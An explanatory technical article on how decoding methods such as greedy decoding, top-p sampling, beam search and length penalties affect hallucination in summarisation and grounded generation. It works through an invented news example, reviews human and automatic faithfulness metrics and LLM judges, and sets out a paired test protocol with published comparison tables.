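# Restricted decoding and beam search as ways to reduce hallucination in language models

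## Hallucination, decoding and beam search

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A separate decoding procedure uses these probabilities to produce a finished text. It picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it reaches a stopping point. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and returns the best one.

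The same model, given the same document, may or may not produce a sentence that the document supports, depending on the decoding procedure. Researchers call the unsupported content hallucination. Changing the decoding procedure is an attractive remedy because it does not require retraining the model.

### What counts as a hallucination

In everyday use the word covers almost any false statement by a chatbot. The older and narrower sense belongs to tasks with a definite input, such as summarising an article or answering from a document. There, a hallucination is output content that the input neither states nor implies, whether or not it happens to be true. A text is faithful if the input fully supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Take a short invented news item:

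> Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool. Repairs would have cost £400,000.

"Harwick is to lose its swimming pool" is a faithful summary, because a paraphrase that follows from the source is not a hallucination. "The council voted to repair the pool" contradicts the source. "The council voted to close the outdoor pool" is consistent with the source but adds a detail, since the item doesn't specify whether the pool is outdoors. If it is, the sentence is both factual and hallucinated. Conversely, if the reporter got the figure wrong and repairs would have cost £600,000, a summary that repeats £400,000 is faithful but false.

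The distinction goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* calls an error intrinsic if the summary misrepresents material from the document, and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. Trained annotators marked up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles by four systems. For each system, between 73 and 79 per cent of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90 per cent of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. A more durable finding is that 77 per cent of the human-written summaries in the same dataset also contained hallucinations. Each of these "summaries" is the introductory sentence that a journalist wrote for the article, and it often carries facts that the rest of the article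 does not repeat.

Some additions were correct. One model summarised an article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and added the year of the election, 2016, which the article never mentioned. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they improve the summary, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. Even a true addition is unwelcome in translation, or in a summary that has to stick to its source.

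*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word has since shifted from meaning output without support in a source to meaning output that is simply false. In one of its examples, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might count that as a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. The paper proposes that every evaluation specify its reference (a document, a database, the world) and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Its definition is less strict than the one above because it counts only claims that are false according to the reference, so the word "outdoor" in the Harwick example could well be classed as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination.

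The meaning of "extrinsic" has also shifted. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) applies it to content that isn't grounded in the model's training data. "Contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are safer terms.

The input-relative sense of hallucination is more practical for work on decoding because the evidence needed to check for it is already available during decoding. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) relays an argument by Augenstein and co-authors that checking factuality requires an outside authority, whereas checking for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

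### The probability of a text

A model that gives probabilities for single tokens thereby gives one for any complete text. Write *x* for the input and *y* for an output made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the input and everything already written:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid y_1, x)\cdots p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)$$

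The model computes each factor from raw scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. Because an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability at every step, even if it would be absurd in context.

Multiplying many probabilities below one gives a number close to zero, so software adds their logarithms instead. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is always zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means the text is more probable.

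The mode is the most probable complete text. Finding it by brute force is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of just twenty tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search approximate that search with far less computation, while sampling does not try to find the mode.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Suppose a summary of the Harwick item has got as far as "The council voted to close the". Suppose also that the model gives the next word as "town" with probability 0.5, "outdoor" with 0.4 and "main" with 0.1. (The numbers are invented, each word counts as one token, and the rest of the vocabulary is left out.)

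Greedy decoding takes "town", which has probability 0.5. Suppose the model then assigns 0.55 to "pool", 0.30 to "baths" and 0.15 to "hall", the last because "town hall" is a common phrase. Greedy decoding takes "pool" and the sentence ends, giving "The council voted to close the town pool", which is faithful. The two chosen words have a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. Each was the most probable word at its step, but as Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, this does not guarantee that the whole text is the most probable one.

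Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so in the example "outdoor" would come up four times in ten. When the model samples from the full vocabulary, it can draw from a long tail of bad tokens, which are individually very unlikely but numerous. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) illustrates this with a tail that holds 3 per cent of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens is then almost certain to contain at least one token from the tail, and the model conditions everything that follows on that mistake.

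The usual cure is a top-p cut-off, also called nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced. At each step the procedure

1. sorts the tokens by probability;
2. keeps the smallest set, starting from the top, whose probabilities add up to at least *p*;
3. rescales those probabilities so that they sum to one, and draws from them.

In the example, setting *p* = 0.9 keeps "town" and "outdoor" and drops "main". "Town" is then drawn with probability 0.56 and "outdoor" with probability 0.44. The set of kept tokens grows when many continuations are plausible, and may shrink to a single token when the model concentrates its probability on it. Because the cut-off removes only improbable tokens, "outdoor" stays even though it is unsupported.

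A second common setting is temperature, a constant that divides the logits before softmax. Values below one sharpen the distribution, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero.

### Beam search, step by step

Beam search reduces the risk that a probable early token will lead to an improbable text overall. It keeps the *k* most probable partial texts, where *k* is the beam width. At every step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, adds the new token's log-probability to the running total, and keeps only the *k* extensions with the highest totals. Once the remaining texts have ended or reached a length limit, it returns the one with the highest score. A beam width of 1 is greedy decoding.

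With a width of 2 on the Harwick example, the first step keeps "town" (0.5) and "outdoor" (0.4) and discards "main". For the second step, we assume that the model assigns 0.9 to "pool" and 0.1 to "baths" after "outdoor", which has fewer natural continuations here than "town". Beam search now has five extensions to compare. We also assume that the sentence ends after this step, so the two steps determine the output.

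| Continuation | Probability | Summed log-probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| outdoor pool | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.360 | −1.02 | returned |
| town pool | 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 | −1.29 | kept as runner-up |
| town baths | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.150 | −1.90 | discarded |
| town hall | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | −2.59 | discarded |
| outdoor baths | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 | −3.22 | discarded |

Greedy decoding ended with "The council voted to close the town pool", which has probability 0.275. Beam search ended with "The council voted to close the outdoor pool", which has probability 0.36, so it did better by the measure that both procedures use. It also found the mode, because no continuation of the discarded "main" could have exceeded 0.1. Beam search is not guaranteed to find the mode in general, since the most probable complete text may begin with words that fall outside the top *k* early on.

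As of 2026, according to Aboulalaâ, developers have largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing, where it tends to produce short, bland or repetitive text. It suits tasks in which the input largely determines the output, such as translation, speech recognition and summarization. The input-relative sense of hallucination also applies most naturally to these tasks.

### The length penalty

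Summed log-probabilities have a built-in bias. Each further token adds a number that is zero or negative, so a longer text nearly always scores below a shorter one, and plain beam search favours short outputs. The standard correction divides the sum by a quantity that grows with length. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a widely known version, in which |*y*| is the number of tokens and α sets the strength:

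$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{lp(y)}, \qquad lp(y) = \frac{(5+|y|)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}}$$

With no length correction (α = 0), a five-token summary with a log-probability of −4.0 beats a twelve-token summary with −5.0. The shorter summary still wins at α = 0.2, the value that Google's engineers settled on, by −3.61 to −4.06. At α = 0.6, the longer one wins by −2.68 to −2.94. This seemingly minor setting can therefore decide which text a reader sees, and a longer text has more room for claims that need support.

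### The score contains no test of support

These formulas include no check on whether the source supports the output. The source affects the result only through the probabilities, which are all conditional on *x*, and a good model will usually give supported words higher probabilities. In the worked example, beam search chose "outdoor" because "pool" so often follows it, with no check for the word, or for evidence of it, in the news item. With other invented numbers, beam search could have returned the faithful sentence and greedy decoding the hallucinated one, so experiments are needed to show which method hallucinates less in practice.

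Training does not supply the missing test either. Aboulalaâ writes of the language model that "no term in its objective refers to the world", and no term refers to support in a source document either. Maynez and colleagues note that summarization systems are trained to maximise the likelihood of the reference summaries, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness. When 77 per cent of the references contain hallucinations, a model that fitted them perfectly would give unsupported additions a high probability, and a better search would find those additions more reliably. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) suggest that a model uncertain about the next token may also favour words that were frequent in its training data, whatever the source contains. A procedure that ranks texts purely by probability has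 no basis for rejecting those words when the source does not support them.

Google's translation system did add one term about the source, a coverage penalty. It uses the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each output word draws on each source word, to lower the score of a translation in which some source words receive little or no attention. This discourages omissions but not invented words, because adding a word to the output cannot reduce coverage.

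### Where one can intervene

One can intervene at five points to make the output better supported by the source, and the Harwick sentence illustrates each. First, one can change the type or width of the search; greedy decoding happened to return "town pool". Second, one can lower the scores of suspect tokens. A penalty of 0.3 on the log-probability of "outdoor" would have been enough to reverse the result. Third, one can forbid "outdoor" entirely, typically by setting its logit to minus infinity. Fourth, one can let the search finish and then choose among the completed candidates by some measure other than probability; "town pool" was the runner-up in the beam. Fifth, one can edit the finished output to remove the word that the source does not support.

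These options require different levels of access to the model. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) distinguish algorithms that work on individual tokens, which generally need the model's logits or probabilities, from algorithms that work on partial or complete texts and can often treat the model as a black box. Changing the search, the scores or the allowed tokens usually requires running the model oneself or using whatever controls its provider exposes, whereas choosing among finished candidates and editing afterwards require only the text.

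## Measuring unsupported content before and after a decoding change

A change at any of these five points reduces hallucination if the system produces less unsupported content with the new decoding settings than with its present ones. The count under the present settings is the baseline, and it has to come from the documents, prompt and model that the finished system will use. Published rates depend too heavily on the documents and the counting rule to replace it.

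### What to count

Most researchers count an output as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported, but people who give one verdict per summary don't reliably follow this rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared the results with each summary's human label. If annotators had followed the rule, their labels should have tracked the worst sentence. On two of the benchmarks, the labels tracked the average across sentences more closely with all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five.

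Overly strict models could produce the same pattern, so an annotator reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. The annotator found that 61 of the 78 sentences were unfaithful. Raters often label a three-sentence summary faithful when only one of its sentences is unfaithful.

It is safer to have raters mark each sentence as supported or unsupported and to compute the verdict on the whole summary from those marks. The marks give both the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence and the share of all sentences that are unsupported. Raters should still mark a statement as a hallucination if it is true but absent from the source, though such statements are worth recording separately.

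### What the automatic measures compute

Human rating is slow and expensive, so most experiments on decoding lean on automatic scores.

The oldest metrics count shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that an output and a reference text have in common, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. Other metrics count the overlap with the source instead. In the Harwick item, four of the seven words in the faithful paraphrase "Harwick is to lose its swimming pool" appear in the source. The count is seven of eight for "The council voted to close the outdoor pool" and six of seven for "The council voted to repair the pool", which contradicts the source. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so "lose" can earn partial credit, but a wrong word of a similar kind can earn credit too.

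Entailment classifiers test whether the source implies the output. FactCC compares a sentence with the document and gives one verdict on the whole sentence. DAE (dependency arc entailment) splits the sentence into grammatical relations, such as the one between "outdoor" and "pool", and tests each of them. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) write in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* that early classifiers that processed the whole document at once often did badly, and that later ones improved by dividing it into segments.

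Question-answering measures check whether the output and the source give the same answers to the same questions. Q² generates a question from the output ("Which pool did the council vote to close?"), looks for the answer in the source and compares it with the output's answer, either word by word or with an entailment model. QuestEval also generates questions from the source, so omissions lower its score as well as inventions. Both measures run several models in sequence, which makes them slow and adds places where errors can occur.

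A language-model judge receives the source, the output and instructions for classifying the output against the source. One such prompt offers five options, two of which count as hallucination: the output contains everything in the source and more (unsupported addition), or it disagrees with the source (contradiction).

Human raters remain the standard for checking all of these. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had three people rate each of 200 examples as having major, minor or no factual errors, and took the majority rating.

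### How well the measures agree with people

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested measures from all of these automatic families on four datasets, using 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and five decoding methods. The tasks were dialogue and question answering, with no summarisation. To compare the measures with human judgment, they used five sets of responses already labelled for hallucination.

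| Measure | Average agreement with human labels | Range over the five sets | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 | weighted F1 |
| Critic (entailment, trained on dialogue) | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 | weighted F1 |
| Ensemble of five measures | 0.72 | 0.42–0.96 | PRAUC |
| Q² with entailment | 0.68 | 0.54–0.82 | PRAUC |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.65 | 0.43–0.83 | PRAUC |
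| UniEval consistency (pretrained scorer) | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 | PRAUC |

Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for yes-or-no verdicts. PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines them for continuous scores across all thresholds, so the two metrics are not directly comparable. Random guessing gives 0.50 on PRAUC and 0.50 to 0.56 on weighted F1, so UniEval's score is at chance level. The "GPT-4" judge was actually GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

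Even 0.74 is less impressive than it looks, because on some datasets a measure can score that high by labelling almost every response as hallucinated. In two of the dialogue sets, more than 80 per cent of the responses contained hallucinations. When Kulkarni and colleagues converted UniEval scores to yes-or-no labels, all but one response in each set was labelled as hallucinated, yet the weighted F1 scores were 0.75 and 0.74. The GPT-4 judge scored 0.84 and 0.71 on the same two sets, so it did worse than UniEval on the second.

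The measures also agree poorly with one another, so the same decoding change can raise one score and lower another. Most rank correlations between them were weak, and on the sets just mentioned the UniEval score correlated negatively with the GPT-4 judge's. Wan and colleagues compared greedy decoding with beam search on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles whose references often contain hallucinations. Beam search slightly improved DAE, QuestEval and source-based BERTScore but slightly worsened FactCC.

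### Newer judges

Larger models make better judges, though the gain is uneven. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on four datasets of labelled summaries. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries caught and the share of clean ones passed. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The best general-purpose judge averaged 77.4 per cent. On FaithBench, a set of 75 articles chosen because detectors disagreed about their summaries, no judge working without examples exceeded 68.8 per cent.

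Their own method, FaithJudge, reached 84.0 per cent on FaithBench. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries by different models, in which people have marked the hallucinations. FaithJudge shows the judge nine of these before asking about the tenth. The gain therefore requires annotating several summaries of every test article. This is practical for a decoding experiment because the same articles can be reused for every setting tested.

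FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that annotators had marked as containing an unwanted hallucination, and 27 of the 203 clean ones. With these error rates, a true fall in the hallucination rate from 45 to 35 per cent would appear as a fall from about 44 to 37 per cent. An imperfect judge therefore understates a real improvement if its error rates are the same under both settings. If the new setting replaces crude errors with subtle ones that the judge misses, the measured improvement may not be real. FaithJudge also passed 50 of 84 summaries whose only additions were "benign", meaning absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, although these additions are hallucinations by the definition used here.

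*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's benchmark, compares the verdicts of judge models with human ratings of 320 responses. Of the two judges it adopted, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5 72 per cent. About 79 per cent of the responses were grounded in their documents, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed more often than either. Raw agreement is therefore a poor way to choose a judge. Google's researchers used macro-F1, which gives grounded responses and the rarer ungrounded ones equal weight as classes, and their best judge scored only about 65 out of 100.

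Comparing two outputs seems to be easier than judging one alone. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rank summaries. On faithfulness, the models' preference between two summaries matched the human majority in 73 to 83 per cent of pairs. The experiment also found favouritism, so a model should not grade its own output. Human summaries outscored Claude's on faithfulness by 0.49 points on a five-point scale without Claude's own ratings, and by 0.26 with them.

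### How often current models add unsupported content

Published baseline hallucination rates for recent models range from below 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Much of the spread arises because people count different things and use different documents. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, scores summaries with its own detector. The older version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard* used short articles, with a median of about 217 words, and the company has since introduced a harder set that includes legal, medical and technical texts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) instead reports how often models answer questions about things not mentioned in the supplied document.

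| Source | Unit counted | Documents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, older set, August 2025 | summaries with a hallucination | short articles | 0.6–1.1% for the top models |
| Vectara, newer set | summaries with a hallucination | over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens | 3.3% for the best model; over 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | responses that lack support or evade the request | up to 32,000 tokens | 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% for GPT-5, 64% for OpenAI's o3 |
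| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | single claims without support in the source | five varied datasets | 20–28%, depending on model and dataset |
| *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* | invented answers to trap questions | 32,000 tokens | below 10% for 7 of 35 models; above 25% for 17 |

These models all date from spring 2026 or earlier. Every figure except the last comes from detectors or judges with the weaknesses described above, so the differences between rows are more informative than the exact values. The best rate on Vectara's newer set, which has longer and harder documents, is roughly three or more times the best rate on its older set. Within the newer set, Vectara also found higher rates for long articles than for short ones. GPT-5 has two very different rates in the table, partly because Google's benchmark requires long answers and counts evasive ones as failures.

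Context length also affects how often models invent answers to questions. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* found that no model kept its rate of invented answers below 10 per cent at 200,000 tokens, even at its best temperature. A baseline measured on short documents would badly understate the rate on long ones.

### When a better score misleads

The easiest way to avoid unsupported statements is to repeat the source. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system returning the whole article would technically avoid hallucination. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2022), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues tested whether earlier remedies did more than increase copying. They measured how faithful control systems became as they copied more, and found that the remedies did not consistently beat a control that copied the same amount. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness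 and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2023), Dreyer, Liu and colleagues varied the amount of copying directly by constraining decoding. Less copying generally led to more errors, but the rate of increase depended on the training data.

Automatic scores can exaggerate the benefit, because some of them reward word overlap with the source whether or not the output is faithful. A simple check is to measure the share of four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the source. The first sentence of the Harwick item, copied whole, and "Harwick is to lose its swimming pool" are both faithful, but the share is 100 per cent for the first and zero for the second. If a new decoding setting lowers the hallucination rate and sharply raises this share, the fair comparison is with a simpler method that copies just as much. Copying is acceptable for some uses, but quoting the source directly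 would then take less computation.

Each extra sentence gives a summary another chance to fail under the strict rule, which counts a summary as a failure if any sentence contains something unsupported. If each sentence independently has a 5 per cent chance of containing unsupported content, 34 per cent of eight-sentence summaries will fail, against 14 per cent of three-sentence summaries. A different length penalty could therefore more than halve the failure rate by shortening the summaries, even if individual sentences were no more reliable.

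Short answers can also be uninformative, even when the source supports them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives an example in which a model was asked to summarise the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report. It responded only that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports that response, but Google's researchers count such responses as failures, using a separate check of whether the response addresses the request. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate but publishes the share of articles each model summarised and the average length of the summaries. Without such figures, a system that skips difficult documents looks more faithful than one that attempts them.

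ROUGE compares an output with a reference text written by a person, which may itself contain hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues found them in most of the references they examined. Suppose the reference for the Harwick item reads "The council voted to close the outdoor pool", and the source doesn't support "outdoor". An output identical to this reference gets a perfect ROUGE-L score of 1. The faithful output "The council voted to close the town pool" shares seven of its eight words with the reference and gets 0.875, so the hallucinated output scores higher.

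ROUGE can be misleading even when the effect is less direct. On a second news dataset, CNN/DailyMail, Wan and colleagues found that beam search lowered ROUGE-L from 30.9 to 30.0 relative to greedy decoding but improved all four of their faithfulness scores. Someone choosing between the two by ROUGE-L alone would have kept greedy decoding.

Human references are also not always a sound standard of faithfulness. In one of the datasets used by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, writers explain research papers to the general public and often add background that the paper lacks. Automatic checkers found source support for 69 per cent of the claims in these human summaries, a smaller share than for any of the five models. The gap disappeared when the checkers could also search the web. The additions were mostly true, but a system that must stick to its source should not learn to imitate them.

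### A test protocol

The following procedure guards against most of these problems.

1. Draw the inputs before looking at any output. Take one sample from the kind of document the model was trained on and another from outside it, and report the two separately. Detectors need this split as much as decoders do: the Critic classifier, trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 on one dialogue set and 0.49 on another from a different benchmark.
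2. Generate a pair of outputs for every input, keeping the model and prompt fixed and changing only the decoding setting. If either setting involves sampling, generate several outputs per input, since a single draw may be lucky.
3. Remove all signs of which setting produced which output and shuffle the order. Have three people mark every sentence against the source, and have a further reader settle disagreements. Existing labels deserve the same scrutiny; *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) warns against treating benchmark annotations as fixed truth.
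4. Beside the hallucination rate, report the average length, the share of copied four-word sequences and the number of refusals, and count the supported claims as well as the unsupported ones.
5. Use an automatic judge to extend the test to more inputs only after measuring its errors on the human-rated sample, under both settings. The judge should be neither the model under test nor a metric that the new procedure itself uses to choose outputs.

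Pairing the two outputs helps when they differ by only a few words. To train a summariser, Ye and colleagues pair nearly identical texts, such as the two highest-scoring results of one beam search, so that style and structure don't distract from a factual difference. This helps human raters too, since someone who sees "town pool" beside "outdoor pool" can easily tell which word to check. When both settings produce the same text, one rating covers both.

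Pairing also reduces the sampling error. Suppose that 90 of 200 outputs contain a hallucination under the old setting, a rate of 45 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.45 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{200}} \approx 0.45 \pm 0.07$$

so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 38 to 52 per cent. Suppose the new setting yields 76 hallucinated outputs, or 38 per cent. If the two sets of outputs came from different documents, the interval for the difference would be 7 points plus or minus 9.6, which is compatible with no improvement at all.

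When both settings are tested on the same 200 documents, only the documents whose verdict changed affect the comparison. If 22 went from hallucinated to faithful and 8 went the other way, the difference is still 7 points, but its interval narrows to plus or minus 5.3, which excludes zero. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the same two counts. If 60 documents had improved and 46 had got worse, the net change would still be 14 documents, but the interval would be about plus or minus 10 points and would include zero. A report of the test should therefore give both counts as well as the two rates.

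A lower base rate requires many more outputs. At 5 per cent, only about ten of 200 outputs contain hallucinations, and the margin of plus or minus 3 points is larger than the gain from halving the rate. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 1,800 outputs. Few teams can pay three people to read that many, so in practice teams either rely on a calibrated judge for most of the sample or choose documents on which the old setting often fails. A sample of such documents can still show which setting is better on difficult documents, but its hallucination rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Teams also need to generate fresh outputs from the old setting, because documents picked for one bad output would often get a better one on a second draw even if the decoding had not changed.

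## Choosing between sampling, greedy decoding and beam search

The first decoding setting to test is the type of search. According to Aboulalaâ, deployed conversational systems use top-p sampling by default. When the output has to stick to a source, greedy decoding or beam search does better than sampling in most experiments, but the size of the advantage varies a great deal, and in some tests it disappears.

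### Why random draws add unsupported content

Suppose that at every step a model gives a total probability of 1 per cent to words that the source does not support. The chance that a sampled summary of 60 tokens contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{60} = 1-0.547 \approx 0.45$$

A risk that looks negligible for one token therefore spoils almost half of the summaries. If a cut-off such as top-p reduced the risk to 0.2 per cent per token, the share of spoiled summaries would fall to 11 per cent.

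This simple model ignores how much the risk varies from word to word. It is almost zero at "to" in "voted to close" and much higher just before "pool". Concentrating the same total risk in three words, at 20 per cent each, barely changes the result (49 per cent). It does change the remedy, because a top-p cut-off that removes scattered improbable words will usually leave in errors this probable, as it did "outdoor".

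The calculation also leaves out the effect of a bad token on the text after it, since one badly sampled token can lead the model to write a whole false statement. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT continue pairs of passages whose openings differed by a word. In a passage about deaths from pneumonia, ChatGPT continued "In older age groups, men" with the correct statement that men are at higher risk than women. When "women" replaced "men", it continued the sentence as though women were more susceptible.

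Greedy decoding avoids an unsupported word only when the model gives some supported word a higher probability. When the unsupported word is the most probable, greedy decoding picks it every time, while sampling sometimes picks a supported one. For this reason, the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures can entrench errors.

Whether sampling or greedy decoding makes fewer errors depends on how often the source supports the model's most probable word, which varies with the model and its training data. For example, a summary might have ten points at which the model chooses between one supported and one unsupported word. If the unsupported word has a probability of 0.1 at nine of them and 0.7 at the tenth, sampling makes 9 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.6 errors on average, and greedy decoding makes one. If the unsupported word has a probability of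 0.6 at all ten, sampling makes six errors on average, and greedy decoding makes ten.

### Human ratings of news summaries

Wan and colleagues ran the most informative of the older comparisons, because people judged the results. They tested two versions of BART-large, a summarization model with 406 million parameters, one trained for CNN/DailyMail and the other for XSum. They used a width of 10 for beam search and a top-p of 0.9 for sampling. Under the rating instructions, added information counted as an error. For example, saying that a fire broke out at 2 am was a major error if the article gave no time.

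| Method | CNN/DailyMail: no error | Minor | Major | XSum: no error | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 92.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 45.0% | 12.0% | 43.0% |
| Sampling | 81.5% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 32.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Beam search | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 43.5% | 12.0% | 44.5% |

On CNN/DailyMail, 37 of the 200 summaries generated by sampling contained an error, compared with 15 for greedy decoding and 4 for beam search. These differences are too large to be due to chance. On XSum, sampling again did worst, but beam search produced 87 faithful summaries out of 200 and greedy decoding produced 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

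Differences in the training data most likely explain the contrast. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail are highlights that mostly stay close to the article's wording, so a model trained on them tends to give its highest probabilities to supported text. XSum's references are the introductory sentences in which Maynez and colleagues found so many hallucinations, so a better search may find more of the additions that the model learned from them. Wan and colleagues did not isolate this cause, and the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, XSum summaries are single sentences that rephrase more.

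Part of the gain on CNN/DailyMail may also come from copying the source article. Beam search raised BERTScore against the source from 93.2 to 94.2, which could reflect closer wording as well as fewer errors.

Sampling produces more unsupported content as the top-p setting rises, according to the automatic scores. The next table gives the percentage of sentences in which the DAE classifier found at least one unsupported relation, for BART and PEGASUS (a summarization model with 568 million parameters).

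| Setting | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | BART, XSum | PEGASUS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| Greedy | 8.2 | 15.4 | 65.4 | 68.3 |
| Top-p 0.1 | 8.2 | 15.4 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 70.1 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 76.1 | 72.7 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

On CNN/DailyMail, moving from greedy decoding to a top-p of 0.5 worsens results by about two points, and most of the harm comes at values above 0.7. Someone who needs some variety can therefore get a little without much harm.

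The figures for BART on XSum look wrong. At a top-p of 0.1, sampling almost always has only one token to choose from, so the result should match greedy decoding, as it does in the other three columns. For BART on XSum, the error rate instead jumps by 11 points at 0.1 and stays flat at higher values, as if the cut-off had never taken effect. If the summaries that people rated came from the same set-up, the 32.0 per cent for sampling on XSum may come from sampling the full vocabulary. PEGASUS gives a more reliable estimate of how much sampling at a top-p of 0.9 raises the error rate on this dataset, about eight points.

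Sampling had no compensating advantage in informativeness. Wan and colleagues asked people to pick the most and least informative of five summaries of each article, two of them from faithfulness-aware methods covered in a later section. Each method's score is its share of "most" votes minus its share of "least" votes. Sampling scored lowest on both datasets, with −23.8 on CNN/DailyMail and −20.5 on XSum. Beam search scored 8.5 and 1.8, and greedy decoding −8.2 and 3.0. However, beam search took about four hours of computing per run, compared with two for the other methods.

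### Dialogue and questions without a source

BART is one small model trained for one task. Kulkarni and colleagues tested 37 models from the OPT, Llama, OLMo, Phi and Gemma families. They compared greedy decoding, beam search with a width of 3, sampling from the full vocabulary, top-p sampling at 0.95 and top-k sampling, which draws from the *k* most probable tokens (here 40).

The decoding comparison used two datasets. FaithDial provides a conversation and a snippet of knowledge that the reply should stick to. TruthfulQA has 817 questions built around common misconceptions and provides no source, so it tests factuality.

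On both FaithDial and TruthfulQA, greedy decoding and beam search generally scored better than the three kinds of sampling, and the differences were statistically significant on most metrics. On FaithDial, the trend did not hold for BERTScore, whether it compared the reply with the reference or with the knowledge snippet. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that weaker models produced repetitive text when they always chose probable words. On TruthfulQA, the decoding method made no significant difference to UniEval's consistency score (*p* = 0.21), but this is weak evidence because that scorer agreed with human labels no better than chance.

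The experiment was broad enough that the result for BART is unlikely to be specific to that model. How much a user would gain is less clear, because a significance test shows that a difference exists, not how large it is. All the scores are automatic, and the 37 models are different sizes and versions from only five families.

When the model has no source to draw on, the advantage of greedy decoding is much less certain. Li and colleagues asked questions in five fields, then had GPT-4 extract the factual statements from each answer and check them against its own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of Llama 2-Chat 7B's answers that contained a false statement.

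| Field | Greedy | Beam search, width 5 | Top-p 0.5 | Top-k 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 69.1 | 73.1 | 79.7 | 76.3 |
| Finance | 69.4 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 59.4 |
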